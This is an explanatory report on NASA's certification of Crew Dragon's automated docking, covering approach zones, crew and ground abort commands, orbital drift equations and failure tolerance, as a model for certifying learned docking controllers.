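# NASA's certification of Crew Dragon's automated docking as a model for certifying learned controllers with human override

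## Human-rating, Crew Dragon and learned controllers

SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule carries astronauts to and from the International Space Station. It docks with the station automatically while its crew watches. On 10 November 2020, NASA certified the capsule, its Falcon 9 rocket and their ground systems for regular flights with astronauts. NASA (2020) called Crew Dragon the first new crew spacecraft to earn that approval since the space shuttle, nearly 40 years earlier.

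Engineers now want to use learned controllers for manoeuvres such as docking. These controllers turn measurements into commands using a rule produced by training instead of one written by an engineer. NASA's approval of Crew Dragon is an obvious model to consider, because a public authority examined an automatic system with people aboard, set conditions and put its decision in writing. The question is which of those conditions would still protect a crew if the controller were a trained neural network.

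Crew Dragon did not meet all of the conditions itself, so it is not an example of full automation backed by full human override. NASA requires that a crew be able to fly its spacecraft manually, but it gave Crew Dragon a waiver, a documented decision to let a system fly without meeting a requirement. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) reported the waiver from an audit by NASA's inspector general. The news site ArcaMax, covering the same audit, added that the capsule has made all its dockings with the station automatically.

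### What NASA means by human-rating

Human-rating is NASA's name for making a space system fit to carry people and for checking that it is. NASA (2023), in its technical standard on the subject, gives the idea three tenets:

- The total system can safely conduct its missions with people. For a docking, that takes in the capsule, its sensors and software, and the control room on the ground.
- The design accommodates people and makes use of them. Air and seats come under this tenet, and so do the displays and controls through which a crew can make the flight safer.
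- The crew can recover safely from a hazardous situation, for instance by breaking off an approach and going home.

The standard dates from three years after Crew Dragon's certification, but NASA copied its requirements unchanged from an older rulebook, so it is a fair guide to the agency's thinking in 2020. According to *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, a set of agency slides on the history of the rules, their basic intent has not changed over the decades. The number of technical requirements fell from about 59 in 2003 to about 51 in 2005 and about 32 in 2008, as NASA moved from prescribing designs towards asking each programme to justify its own by analysis.

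NASA still prescribes some features, rather than only setting a maximum probability of losing the crew and leaving the rest to the designers. The slides explain that it has no way to validate an analysis that rests on reliability figures alone. The most debated features are failure tolerance, means of escape and abort, and manual control. They are partly a protection against errors in the calculations, which is a good reason to take them seriously when those calculations have to predict the behaviour of a neural network.

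This work ends with human-rating certification, which NASA defines as an authorisation to operate the system within prescribed parameters and for defined missions. It is therefore narrower than a verdict that the spacecraft is safe. A certificate for trips to the space station does not cover a landing on the Moon, even if much of the software is the same.

NASA also distinguishes "automated" from "autonomous," which people often use interchangeably. "Automated" means that a machine, not a person, controls the operation. "Autonomous" means that the spacecraft can operate without any system on Earth. An astronaut steering by hand with a dead radio is flying autonomously, even if nothing about the flight is automated. A capsule that docks itself is automated, but it is autonomous only if it could finish docking without a link to the ground. NASA requires autonomy in this sense for every function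 whose loss would cause a catastrophe, and a crew with hand controls might satisfy that requirement.

NASA does not keep to the distinction outside its rulebook. NASA (2019) announced that Crew Dragon had "docked autonomously" on its first flight to the station, but the correct term under the rulebook would be "automatically".

### The Commercial Crew Program

After the last shuttle flight in 2011, NASA had to buy seats on Russian Soyuz capsules for up to $90 million each, according to *Unlocking the Future Space Economy*, a report by the agency's own auditor, the Office of Inspector General (OIG). The Commercial Crew Program was meant to end this reliance by having companies own the spacecraft and sell rides to NASA. In 2014 NASA awarded fixed-price contracts of $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX, with 2017 as the target for both. SpaceX's uncrewed test flight, Demo-1, docked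 with the International Space Station on 3 March 2019. Its crewed test flight, Demo-2, brought Bob Behnken and Doug Hurley to the station on 31 May 2020, after a 19-hour trip according to Scientific American's *SpaceX's Crew Dragon Docks with Space Station*. NASA officials signed Crew Dragon's certificate on 10 November, at the end of the readiness review for the first regular mission, Crew-1. NASA OIG's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* reports that by June 2026 SpaceX had completed 12 crewed missions, while Boeing's capsule, Starliner, was still not certified.

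NASA's general definition places certification before a vehicle's first crewed flight, but two astronauts had already flown to the station and back in Crew Dragon when NASA certified it. Agency officials also interpreted the certification differently. The Space Review's *From development to operations, at long last* quotes NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, calling Crew-1 an operational flight. Phil McAlister, who directed commercial spaceflight development at NASA headquarters, said only that development was over and worried that the word "operational" would make people complacent.

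### A written law and a trained network

A controller repeatedly takes in measurements and puts out commands. In a docking, the measurements are the capsule's position, velocity, attitude (which way it points) and rotation rate, and the commands make the thrusters push or turn the capsule. *Autonomous Six-Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Docking Maneuvers via Reinforcement Learning* (Oestreich, Linares and Gondhalekar, 2020) makes it easy to compare a written control law with a neural network because it applies both to the same simulated task, the Apollo manoeuvre in which the command module turned round and docked with the lunar module.

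The written law is a linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control engineering. It sets the capsule's acceleration in proportion to its position error and its velocity error. The constants of proportion, known as gains, come from a calculation that weighs accuracy against thruster use. Along a single line of approach, with gains chosen here only for illustration, the whole law is

acceleration = −(0.0004 × distance + 0.04 × velocity)

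in metres and seconds, with velocity negative when the capsule is closing in. Suppose that the capsule is 20 metres out and closing at 0.1 metres per second. The distance term calls for 0.008 metres per second squared towards the port, the velocity term for 0.004 away from it, and the thrusters deliver the difference.

An engineer can learn much more from those two numbers without running anything. The terms cancel when the closing speed in metres per second is a hundredth of the distance in metres. The capsule brakes whenever it comes in faster than that, which means above 0.2 metres per second at 20 metres and above 0.1 at 10. A capsule that starts from rest will not overshoot, because the square of the velocity gain is four times the distance gain, the ratio proven in textbooks to give the fastest approach without overshoot. These predictions hold only if the thrusters can deliver the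 push and the capsule's mass is what the engineer believed it to be.

Oestreich and colleagues' network does the same job by other means. Thirteen numbers go in: three each for position, velocity and rotation rate, and four for attitude, in the format that spacecraft engineers prefer. They pass through layers of 130, 88 and 60 artificial neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and squeezes the total through a fixed curve. Six numbers come out, three for thrust and three for torque. The network has about 19,000 adjustable numbers in all. (The comparison is a little unfair to it, since the written law covers only the capsule's movement through space and the network also controls which way it points. A written law for attitude would add another formula, though not 19,000 numbers.)

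Those numbers came from reinforcement learning, a process of scored trial and error, rather than from a person choosing each one. The network flies a simulated approach, the simulator computes a reward, and a training algorithm shifts the weights towards actions that did better than expected. The algorithm, proximal policy optimization, limits how far each update can move the controller from its previous version, so that one misleading batch of trials cannot ruin it. Oestreich and colleagues subtracted points for departing from the acceleration that the written law would have commanded, for pointing the wrong way, for heavy use of the thrusters and for collisions, and they gave a bonus for docking.

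The engineers gave their requirements, including that the capsule should not hit its target, to the training process. In the written control law, they could set the speed at contact by moving the aiming point slightly off the port, and a reviewer can see what that offset is for. The network has no single weight that represents the collision rule or the braking speed. To find out what the network commands at 20 metres and 0.1 metres per second, an engineer has to run it, and the result gives no firm assurance about 21 metres without further analysis.

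The controller's 19,000 numbers are very hard to interpret, although anyone with the file can inspect them. This difficulty doesn't come from randomness, because the finished controller always gives the same command for the same state. Oestreich and colleagues varied the network's actions at random only during training, to let it explore, and then switched the variation off.

It also matters little whether a machine picked the numbers, since the gains of the written law come from an optimisation too. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) goes further and has a language model propose gains for a spacecraft controller, while a separate checker tests whether each proposal comes with a valid mathematical guarantee. Engineers fixed the form of the law beforehand, and the spacecraft runs only the resulting formula, not the language model. A reviewer can therefore examine that controller much as they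 would any other written law. For certification, the trouble with a learned controller is that training has supplied the rule itself.

Learned controllers may be worth the difficulty of certifying them because reinforcement learning can work where the dynamics are hard to model, and the trained network needs little onboard computing power. On 27 May 2025, a team from the US Naval Research Laboratory used a trained network to steer Astrobee, a small free-flying robot that carries no crew, inside the International Space Station. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)*, believe this was the first time anyone had controlled a free-flyer in space this way, and they estimate that developing and deploying a new behaviour takes minutes to hours.

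*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) notes that training such a network takes thousands to millions of simulated runs, which forces designers to keep the simulator simple enough to be fast. They can start the training on a textbook model and refine it on a more realistic one, but the network is still trained only on what the simulator contains.

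### Why nobody can list what the controller will do

If engineers cannot read the rule, they cannot instead check the command it gives in every state, because there are too many states. Position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate take three numbers each, or twelve in all (the fourth attitude number in Oestreich and colleagues' network is redundant). If each of the twelve could take just 100 values, there would be 100¹², or 10²⁴, combinations. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 32 million years.

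Dividing a 200-metre approach into 100 values gives steps of two metres, which are too coarse for judging the moment when two docking rings touch. The table would also leave out weak thrusters, faulty sensors, half-empty tanks and the order in which failures occur.

The written law must handle the same 10²⁴ states, but they don't have to be checked one by one because a single formula covers them all. Real flight software also has modes, timers, fault checks and thousands of branches, so nobody can list all of its behaviour either. NASA acknowledges in a note to its rule on critical software that it is very difficult to prove that a complex system has no hazardous behaviour, so the spacecraft must have some way to limit the harm if such behaviour occurs. Learned controllers should therefore not be held to a standard of complete enumeration that no crewed spacecraft has ever met.

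Conventional software offers traceability. A reviewer can start from a requirement, such as a limit on closing speed, and find the lines of code that enforce it and the tests that exercise them. The reviewer can also trace a line of code back to a requirement, and a line that traces to none is suspect. When a test reveals a fault, a programmer can change the lines responsible and retest whatever depends on them.

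Engineers can trace a requirement for the network only as far as a term in the reward and a set of simulated approaches, and they have no line of code to correct if something is wrong. They can change the reward and retrain the network, but that may change all 19,000 parameters, including those behind behaviour that had already passed its tests. The earlier test results would then no longer apply.

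Traceability does not make software correct. Boeing's engineers wrote Starliner's code in the ordinary way, and software work was still delaying its next attempt when NASA certified Crew Dragon, eleven months after Starliner's first uncrewed flight had ended early. But the engineers could at least go through the code line by line.

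## How Crew Dragon docks without a pilot

NASA reads the code, but its rules for spacecraft visiting the station deal largely with where a vehicle is, how fast it moves and where it would go if its engines stopped. A reviewer can check those things without knowing how the controller arrives at its commands, so the same checks could apply to a neural network. These checks protect the station much better at a distance than in the last 20 metres.

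The rules a commercial vehicle must follow to visit the station are in document SSP 50808. NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2017) lists it among the documents that form the basis for certifying a crew vehicle.

### The zones around the station

Mission planners draw two imaginary boundaries around the station. The outer one is the approach ellipsoid, an egg-shaped region with its long axis along the station's path. NASA's *Crew Dragon Exits Station’s Approach Ellipsoid* (2020) gives its size as 4 kilometres long, 2 wide and 2 deep. The inner one is the keep-out sphere, which extends 200 metres from the station's centre of mass, according to Mancuso's *SpaceX Crew Dragon Demo-2 Mission*, an article for the National Space Society.

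The ellipsoid dates from the mid-1990s, when the European and Japanese space agencies proposed building their own cargo ships for the station. *From Where did the Visiting Vehicle Requirements Come* (Lane, 2015) explains that the ellipsoid left each partner free to design its own flight path while giving NASA clear lines at which to assess the safety margins. A bigger zone has more margin but takes up more space, and with a small one, a minor change in the analysis can become a safety problem.

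The boundaries matter because of the rules that go with them. Sargent, Mitchell and colleagues (2011), in *A Fault Management Strategy for Autonomous Rendezvous and Capture with the ISS*, list the requirements for Cygnus, an uncrewed cargo ship whose designers had to satisfy SSP 50808:

- Until Cygnus begins its approach, any path that it would follow with its engines off must stay outside the ellipsoid for at least 24 hours.
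- Until it has permission to enter the keep-out sphere, any such path must stay outside the sphere for at least four orbits, or about six hours.

Both rules also apply when an engine quits partway through a burn. A separate requirement covers ordinary errors in navigation and thrust. Before the approach begins, 99.73 percent of possible flight paths must stay outside the ellipsoid, so about one in 370 may enter it.

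None of these requirements mentions the method that the vehicle uses to choose its burns.

### From 7.5 kilometres to contact

Crew-1 launched from Florida on 15 November 2020, five days after NASA certified the capsule. NASA's *Mission Timeline for Launch Sunday, Nov. 15 at 7:27:15 p.m. EST* allowed about 27 and a half hours between liftoff and contact with the station, and the capsule was to spend most of that time catching up with it. A spacecraft in a lower orbit circles the Earth faster, so a capsule one kilometre below the station gains on it by about 1.7 metres per second without using fuel. Crew-1 was to come within 30 kilometres of the station 24 and a half hours after liftoff. The last part of the plan was as follows.

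| Minutes from contact | Event | Distance from the station |
|---|---|---|
| −115 | Go or no-go decision on the approach | |
| −90 | Approach initiation burn | 7.5 km |
| −45 | Waypoint 0 | 400 m, directly below |
| −21 | Waypoint 1, on the docking axis | about 220 m |
| −10 | Waypoint 2 | 20 m |
| −9 | Go or no-go decision on docking | 20 m |
| −5 | Departure from Waypoint 2 | 20 m |
| 0 | Contact and soft capture | 0 |
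| +13 | Docking complete | 0 |

The approach burn was to last 90 seconds and change the capsule's velocity by 0.72 metres per second, about half walking pace. The plan's times imply an average closing speed of about 0.3 metres per second between Waypoints 1 and 2, and about 7 centimetres per second over the last 20 metres.

The capsule needs different sensors as it gets closer to the station. Far out, it uses relative satellite navigation, in which the station radios its raw GPS measurements to the capsule for comparison with the capsule's own. Many of the errors affect both receivers equally and cancel out. Lane's slides show vehicles using this method until they are about 200 metres away, where the station's structure starts to block the satellite signals. Cygnus switches earlier, at about 700 metres, to a lidar, which measures distance and direction by bouncing laser light off reflectors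 on the station. Lane also lists a thermal imager for SpaceX's vehicles. It forms its picture from heat, so it needs no sunlight.

Sunlight affects docking because the station passes from day to night and back on every orbit. NASA requires a crew vehicle to be able to dock over 95 percent of the planned orbit, whatever the lighting, although not every sensor has to work in every condition.

The capsule also flies differently as it nears the station. At long range, the computer plans a burn, carries it out and coasts, sometimes for most of an hour. People have time to check such a burn, and Garguilo reports in *International Space Station Requirement Verification for Commercial Visiting Vehicles* that NASA uses the vehicle's telemetry to independently confirm the parameters of each burn close to the station. Nearer in, the capsule switches to forced motion, firing its thrusters in small bursts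 to stay on a line, and the bursts are too frequent for anyone to approve one at a time. The network that Oestreich and colleagues trained issues commands of this kind, so a learned docking controller would operate mostly in the part of the flight where people cannot check individual commands.

Contact has two stages. In soft capture, latches on the capsule's docking ring catch the ring on the station, and the mechanism absorbs the remaining motion between the two vehicles. The capsule then draws itself in, and in hard capture a set of hooks clamps the two together with an airtight seal. NASA's *International Docking System Standard (IDSS) Interface Definition Document (IDD) Revision F* fixes the geometry of the parts that meet and recommends design values for the conditions at first contact. A docking controller therefore has a published target with stated limits, which most controllers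 lack.

### Who can stop the approach

NASA requires approval from both the spacecraft and the control centre in Houston before the capsule begins its final approach. Houston holds overall authority near the station, while SpaceX's controllers in Hawthorne, California, command the capsule. According to Garguilo, NASA uses a table of go and no-go conditions to decide whether a visiting vehicle is in a safe configuration. Cygnus's requirements likewise allow it to start its approach only after mission control authorises it. Without that authorisation, it does not make the burn and keeps drifting on an orbit 1.4 kilometres below the station, outside the approach ellipsoid.

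Davis (2019), in *Crew Dragon Successfully Docks to International Space Station*, describes how this worked on Demo-1. The controllers held polls during the approach. When the capsule was 20 metres from the port, controllers in Houston noticed that the sun was getting low and decided to wait for more even light. The capsule paused until after sunset, then docked using its own lamps to light the port. Its requirements allowed it to dock in any lighting, but the waypoint let the controllers be more cautious in exchange for a short delay.

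Between decisions, any of four parties can interrupt the approach:

- **The onboard software.** Cygnus has a function that monitors its position and speed against a corridor that narrows towards the station. If the vehicle strays outside, the software starts an abort without asking anyone.
- **Dragon's crew.** The astronauts watch the approach on their displays and can take over from the automation. On Demo-2, Behnken and Hurley flew the capsule by hand in both zones and then gave control back to the computer for the docking.
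- **The station's crew.** They watch too, and they have a small set of commands that they can send to the arriving vehicle.
- **Controllers on the ground.** Hawthorne can command the capsule directly, and Houston can refuse permission to continue.

Whoever intervenes has three main choices. A hold cancels the capsule's motion relative to the station and keeps it at that point while people work on the problem. A retreat backs it away along the docking axis to a safer distance, from which it can try again. An abort of the approach, or breakout, takes it out of the station's neighbourhood altogether on a path that will not bring it back by accident. (NASA's human-rating rules use "abort" for something more drastic, the forced early return of a crew to Earth.)

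So that a crew can intervene when an uncrewed vehicle approaches them, NASA requires that they be able to monitor its path and send it at least three commands: hold, continue and breakout. Station crews tested such commands on the early cargo flights. Spaceflight Now's *Dragon rendezvous profile* shows astronauts checking the hold and abort commands when the cargo Dragon was 250 metres below them. During Crew Dragon's Demo-1 flight, which carried a test dummy and no crew, astronaut Anne McClain told the capsule from the station to back away when it was 140 metres out. It fired its four forward thrusters and withdrew to about 180 metres, where McClain told it to hold.

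These commands each select a manoeuvre that the capsule's own computer flies, so the station's crew cannot use them to steer. A fault in the software that estimates the capsule's position or fires its thrusters may therefore make the breakout command fail too. A learned controller that flew both the approach and the retreat would have the same weakness. For the command to offer any protection, the designers would have to use something other than the learned controller to fly the retreat.

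If the first docking attempt fails, NASA requires that the crew vehicle be able to back off to a safe distance and try again 90 minutes after that attempt. NASA chose 90 minutes because it is a representative time for finding a fault and reconfiguring the vehicle, and because it is about one orbit, so the lighting repeats. If the second attempt fails, the capsule must be able to withdraw and make a final attempt 24 hours after the first. If that fails too, the crew goes home. The capsule has to carry enough supplies for the whole sequence, so nobody has to accept a doubtful docking because propellant or oxygen is running out.

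### Where a capsule drifts with its engines off

Passive safety is the property of a path on which the vehicle misses its target if all thrust stops. It would be easy to judge in empty space, where a capsule at rest would stay at rest and a moving one would carry on in a straight line. In orbit both expectations can be wrong. Engineers work out the drift with the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, which carry the names of two engineers who published them in 1960:

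ẍ = 3n²x + 2nẏ + p

ÿ = −2nẋ + q

z̈ = −n²z + s

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the vehicle's height above the station in metres, and is negative if the vehicle is below.
- y is its distance ahead of the station, in the direction of travel.
- z is its distance to the side, out of the plane of the station's orbit.
- One dot over a letter means a velocity, and two dots mean an acceleration.
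- n is the rate at which the station circles the Earth, about 0.00113 radians per second, or one orbit in about 93 minutes.
- p, q and s are the accelerations that the thrusters supply upwards, forwards and sideways. With the engines off, all three are zero.

The term 3n²x accelerates a vehicle away from the station's altitude, downward if it is below the station and upward if it is above. The two terms with 2n appear because the axes turn with the station. They accelerate a falling vehicle forward and a forward-moving vehicle upward. The last equation describes a sideways swing, like a pendulum's.

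Suppose that the capsule is at rest 200 metres directly below the station when every thruster stops. For a start from rest at height x₀, the equations have the solution

x = (4 − 3 cos nt) x₀

y = 6 (sin nt − nt) x₀

where t is the time in seconds since the thrust stopped. Putting in x₀ = −200 gives this path:

| Minutes after thrust stops | Metres below the station | Metres ahead of the station |
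|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 5 | 234 | 8 |
| 23 | 800 | 685 |
| 46 | 1,400 | 3,770 |
| 93 | 200 | 7,540 |

The cosine never exceeds one, so the bracket in the first formula is never less than one, and the capsule stays at least 200 metres below the station. It therefore misses the station even if the crew are unconscious and the computers have failed. It leaves the approach ellipsoid after about 25 minutes. By the end of the orbit it has climbed back to its starting height and is 7.5 kilometres ahead, and it gains another 7.5 kilometres on every orbit after that.

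This happens because the capsule started out moving slightly too slowly for its altitude, so it sinks, speeds up and pulls ahead. For the same reason, the capsule would have to thrust upwards continuously to hover 200 metres below the station. Doing so for ten minutes would use about 0.46 metres per second of velocity change, nearly two-thirds of what the approach burn needed.

The port Dragon uses is at the front of the station, so the capsule makes its final approach along the velocity axis, the line on which the station travels. A capsule at rest on this line is in the same orbit as the station, a little ahead of it. With x, z and all the velocities at zero, every term in the equations is zero and the capsule stays where it is. It can wait there using little propellant, but it will not drift away on its own.

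By the third equation, a capsule at rest 200 metres to the side of the station would swing into it in about 23 minutes, though it looks equally harmless.

If a capsule approaching the port loses all thrust, its path depends on its distance and speed. At 220 metres out and 0.3 metres per second, its backward motion relative to the station makes it sink below the line of approach. It comes no closer than about 125 metres, then drifts away ahead of the station. At 20 metres out and 7 centimetres per second, it passes only about eight metres below the port five and a half minutes later, and could hit the station or another docked spacecraft. From five metres, it sinks about 40 centimetres and drifts into the docking ring. Shutting everything off in the last few minutes therefore offers no protection, because only working thrusters can prevent a collision.

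The equations assume that the station's orbit is circular, that the capsule is close by and that there is no air. In fact, the thin atmosphere at that height slows both vehicles, and Sargent and colleagues note that the difference in drag can speed up the drift or even reverse it. They therefore chose orbits that separate the vehicles faster than drag could bring them together, which often used more fuel. They used the simple equations to guide the last part of the approach and a more detailed model for the longer transfers.

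Passive safety also covers only failures in which thrust stops. A thruster that jams open, or a controller that keeps pushing the wrong way, can turn a safe path into a dangerous one. Backup hardware handles some of these failures and corridor monitoring handles others, but the drift calculation covers none of them. This limitation would matter more for a neural network, whose most worrying fault is a wrong command issued with high confidence. Before each command, a monitor could still use the drift equations to calculate where the capsule would go if thrust stopped right after it, and block the command if the capsule would drift into the station.

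### What makes docking easy to bound

This is possible partly because the physics of docking is known, and three short equations describe most of the motion. A simulation used to train a docking network can get the dynamics nearly right, which is not true for a robot hand or a car on ice. Sensors are harder to simulate. The Register's *Dragon starts final approach to International Space Station* (2012) reported that the first cargo Dragon's rendezvous sensors needed a last-minute adjustment as it approached the station in May 2012. The engineers had a flight plan with stopping points and people on hand who understood the instrument.

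The station also helps Dragon dock. The Aerospace Corporation (2018) calls a rendezvous cooperative when the two vehicles exchange information in both directions, and gives the station as its example. The station reports its position, keeps a planned attitude and carries reflectors for the visiting vehicle's lasers. A dead, tumbling satellite would do none of this, and there would be no reason to expect a controller trained only on the station to cope with it.

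There are few other actors to predict. Every vehicle near the station follows the same traffic rules, and none enters the approach corridor unannounced. Lane stresses that at some point the command structure has to be unified, so that everyone knows who is in charge. NASA can then analyze only the corridors it intends to use and prohibit the rest, instead of trying to foresee everything a capsule might meet in orbit.

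Docking is also slow. At 7 centimetres per second, the last 20 metres take about five minutes. That is enough time for a computer to run thousands of checks, but it is less clear how much a person can do. For most of the approach, the capsule can also safely retreat to a waypoint on the velocity axis, follow a path that drifts clear of the station or, if necessary, return to Earth. The closer it gets to the port, the more it needs a working controller to do any of these.

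## Tolerating failures in hardware and software

In the last 20 metres before contact, a capsule can't count on drifting clear of the station, so it has to keep working even if some of its parts fail. NASA therefore identifies what could cause a disaster and requires independent protections against each cause. Engineers can apply this method to a learned controller without predicting everything the controller will do. But they have to know whether the protections could fail together, as extra copies of the same neural network could, because they would all make the same mistakes.

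### Hazard analysis

In a hazard analysis, engineers name an event that must not happen, list everything that could cause it, assign controls that stop each cause from leading to it, and verify that every control works. Under NASA's *ISS Safety Requirements Document* (2019), which covers hardware sent to the station, developers should begin the analysis while the design is still a concept and keep it up to date.

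The most obvious hazard for a visiting spacecraft is a collision. In 2007, SpaceX presented its hazard analysis for the cargo version of Dragon to a NASA safety panel in the first of three review phases. SatNews (2007) reported that the engineers spent four days in Houston on 23 hazards, with collision the main topic, and that the panel approved the collision report on the first attempt.

SpaceX and NASA have not published the full collision analysis for Crew Dragon, so the table below gives an illustrative analysis of the hazard "Dragon strikes the station", based on NASA's rules and the design of the Cygnus cargo ship.

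| Cause | Possible controls | How engineers could verify them |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor misreports the distance | Spare sensors, and software that compares their readings | Add sensor errors to simulated approaches |
| A computer miscalculates a command | Several computers that compare commands before a thruster fires | Make the computers fail in a laboratory |
| A thruster jams open or shut | Separate sets of thrusters, and valves that shut off a faulty set | Test the valves, and calculate whether the remaining thrusters are enough |
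| The software commands the wrong burn | A monitor that triggers an abort, and commands from the crew or the ground | Run the flight software in an independent simulation |
| A person sends the wrong command | A confirmation step, and time to cancel | Analyse likely human errors and try the controls with crews |
| All thrust stops | A path that drifts clear, where one exists | Calculate the drift |

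If a neural network flew the approach, the fourth cause would become "the network commands the wrong burn", and the controls could stay the same. The analysis assumes that the controller can be wrong and examines what would stop the capsule if it were.

The controls have to be independent, which NASA defines to mean that no single credible failure, event or environment can eliminate more than one of them. This is hard to achieve. On Cygnus, the monitor that watches the approach corridor uses the same navigation estimate as the software that steers. If that estimate is wrong by ten metres, the spacecraft can leave the corridor while the monitor shows it in the middle. Sargent and colleagues therefore put much of their effort into catching bad measurements before they affect the estimate.

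NASA also ranks the ways to control a hazard. Designers should first try to remove the hazard, then add automatic safety devices, then alarms, and rely on procedures and training only if none of those is enough. Training comes last because it is hard to verify that a crew understands what a control is for, and crews need regular practice to act in time. By this ranking, a person ready to override the controller is one of the weaker protections against a collision.

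NASA recommends that people who did not design a system work out how to test it. According to Garguilo, NASA engineers also run each company's flight software in NASA's own simulation to see whether it detects failures and recovers from them. They could test a trained network the same way, since they need only the finished program.

### How many failures a spacecraft must survive

Three NASA rules apply to different parts of a Crew Dragon flight.

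| What the rule covers | What the vehicle must tolerate |
|---|---|
| Any catastrophic event on a crewed NASA mission | At least one failure |
| Guidance, navigation and flight-path control during the deorbit burn, entry and landing of a commercial crew vehicle | Two failures, or one if the backup is of a different design |
| Catastrophic hazards from a commercial vehicle visiting the station | Two failures |

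The first rule is number 4.3.1 in NASA's human-rating standard. It sets a minimum of one failure, and the programme has to use its design and safety analysis to justify how many failures the system must tolerate and whether the backups should be similar or dissimilar. The second rule comes from paragraph 3.2.3.1 of NASA's requirements for commercial crew vehicles. It doesn't mention docking, but the station's own rule covers docking because a collision could kill the people aboard or destroy the station. For lesser hazards, such as a non-disabling injury, the station's rule requires tolerance of one failure.

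To tolerate two failures, a vehicle needs three controls against the same hazard. Under the station's general safety rules, no combination of two failures, two operator errors or one of each may cause a catastrophe. The human-rating standard also requires a spacecraft to survive at least one inadvertent operator action, even when something else has already failed. An override therefore adds to the analysis, since someone could take over by accident or at the wrong moment.

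NASA exempts some parts. A capsule can't carry a spare pressure hull, for example, so NASA accepts strong materials, generous margins and close inspection instead of a backup. Parachutes are exempt from the two-failure rule for landing but still need some failure tolerance. For other hazards that designers can't control with backups, the human-rating standard requires agreement from the technical authorities, who are independent of the programme, and from the director of Johnson Space Center, who accepts the risk on the crew's behalf.

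Backups count toward a vehicle's failure tolerance only if they are ready to work. Two spare computers in a locker don't count, because the crew would have to install one during the emergency. Designers should also keep backups physically apart. In the standard's example, cables from different power systems run through one conduit, so a single cut would disable them all.

### Why a rescue does not count

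A spacecraft can't meet these rules with a system that saves its crew after a catastrophe. If a rocket explodes during launch and the escape system pulls the capsule clear, the crew may live, but the catastrophe has still happened. NASA similarly excludes fire extinguishers and pressure suits from failure tolerance, because a fire can grow beyond what an extinguisher can handle.

Ending a mission early with the normal systems may count as tolerating a failure. If a capsule loses a navigation sensor 200 metres from the station, backs away on its ordinary thrusters and returns to Earth, the mission has failed, but nothing catastrophic has happened and the capsule has used only equipment it would use on any flight. By the same reasoning, a retreat from the docking port can be a control against collision, provided whatever made the retreat necessary hasn't also disabled the systems needed for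 it.

NASA's documents differ somewhat on whether a crude backup counts towards failure tolerance. The human-rating standard cites the Soyuz capsule's ballistic entry, a steep unguided return, as an example of dissimilar redundancy. The commercial crew requirements classify ballistic entry as an emergency measure and give it no credit towards failure tolerance. A programme that wanted to use a crude backup for a learned controller would need to settle early which view NASA would take.

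Emergency systems do count towards the estimated probability of losing the crew, which is calculated separately. For a commercial mission to the station, the average estimate must be no worse than 1 in 200. A good escape system can lower the estimate without making the vehicle any more tolerant of failures.

### Dragon's computers, sensors and thrusters

More is public about the first cargo Dragon than about Crew Dragon. AmericaSpace's *Despite October Mishap, SpaceX’s Computers Are a Go* (2012) describes three computer units, each a pair of computers that check each other, with 54 processors in all. On an October 2012 flight to the station, one unit dropped out after a suspected radiation hit, leaving two. In *Dragon's "Radiation-Tolerant" Design*, John Muratore, SpaceX's director of vehicle certification, told Aviation Week that this followed from the company's choice of a radiation-tolerant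 design over costly radiation-hardened parts.

AmericaSpace could not establish what would happen if the two remaining units disagreed. Cygnus's sensors show why that matters. Its software compares readings from redundant sensors, and a simplified version of the calculation goes like this:

1. Three sensors give the distance to the port as 50.1, 49.9 and 53.0 metres. The average is 51.0.
2. The differences from the average are −0.9, −1.1 and +2.0 metres. Their squares add up to 6.02.
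3. If each sensor normally had random errors of about 10 centimetres, that sum would exceed 0.1 less than once in a hundred readings. The software concludes that something is wrong.
4. The third sensor is furthest from the average, so the software blames it.

If only the sensors reading 50.1 and 53.0 metres remain, each is 1.45 metres from their average. The software can still detect a fault but can't tell which sensor has it, so the safe response is for the spacecraft to leave.

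Cygnus counts a sensor's faults over a moving window, so it does not reject the sensor for one odd reading. It puts a suspect sensor on probation and restores it if the next readings are clean. To set the alarm threshold, Sargent and colleagues raised the sensor errors in simulated flights until the spacecraft began to violate its safety requirements. The threshold had to be low enough to catch errors of that size but high enough to avoid constant false alarms.

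Comparing sensors can't reveal an error they all share. A GPS satellite with a bad clock causes the same error in every receiver on the ship, so their outputs match even though they are wrong. Cygnus has a second check, which compares the signals from different satellites within each receiver.

Crew Dragon's four computers vote on every command before it reaches a thruster, and the thrusters come in three independent sets. Voting works only if the computers start from identical data, so special hardware ensures that they do. Without it, a faulty part could make healthy computers disagree by sending them different values, which engineers call a Byzantine fault.

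Each of the four flight control modules in NASA's Orion capsule is a pair of processors that check each other, as Kugler explains in *Artemis II's Fault-Tolerant Computer* (2026). If the two disagree, the module sends nothing instead of a wrong answer, and another module carries on. Hodson's *There's A Traitor Among Us* contrasts this design with the voting computers on the rocket that launches Orion.

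Either arrangement would work for a learned controller with a damaged processor. Two healthy processors running the same network would agree, so a disagreement probably means one of them has malfunctioned. But if the network has learned the wrong response, two healthy processors will both produce that response and agree.

Orion also has backup flight software for errors of this kind. According to *How NASA Built Artemis II’s Fault-Tolerant Computer*, a separate team developed this simplified program, which runs on different hardware under a different operating system and takes over automatically if the primary computers fail.

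Crew Dragon has 16 Draco thrusters for manoeuvring, but SpaceX has not published how many the capsule can lose and still dock or retreat. It has also not published how the flight computers resolve conflicting outputs or whether they all run the same program. NASA's certification shows that the agency accepted the design, but outsiders can't tell how much of the design's protection against failures would survive a mistake in the software.

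### When the software is wrong

Because complex software is so hard to prove harmless, NASA's rule 4.3.5 requires a space system to be able to mitigate hazardous behaviour by critical software if that behaviour would cause a catastrophe. Engineers must still try to prevent such behaviour and make it unlikely. The rule covers wrong outputs as well as crashes, and critical software includes programs on the ground.

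This rule, like those for approaching the station, could apply unchanged to a neural network. NASA's software engineering rules similarly forbid any single software event from initiating an identified hazard, and they require software to be able to put the system into a safe state and respond before the hazard takes effect. One bad output from a network must therefore never be enough to cause a collision.

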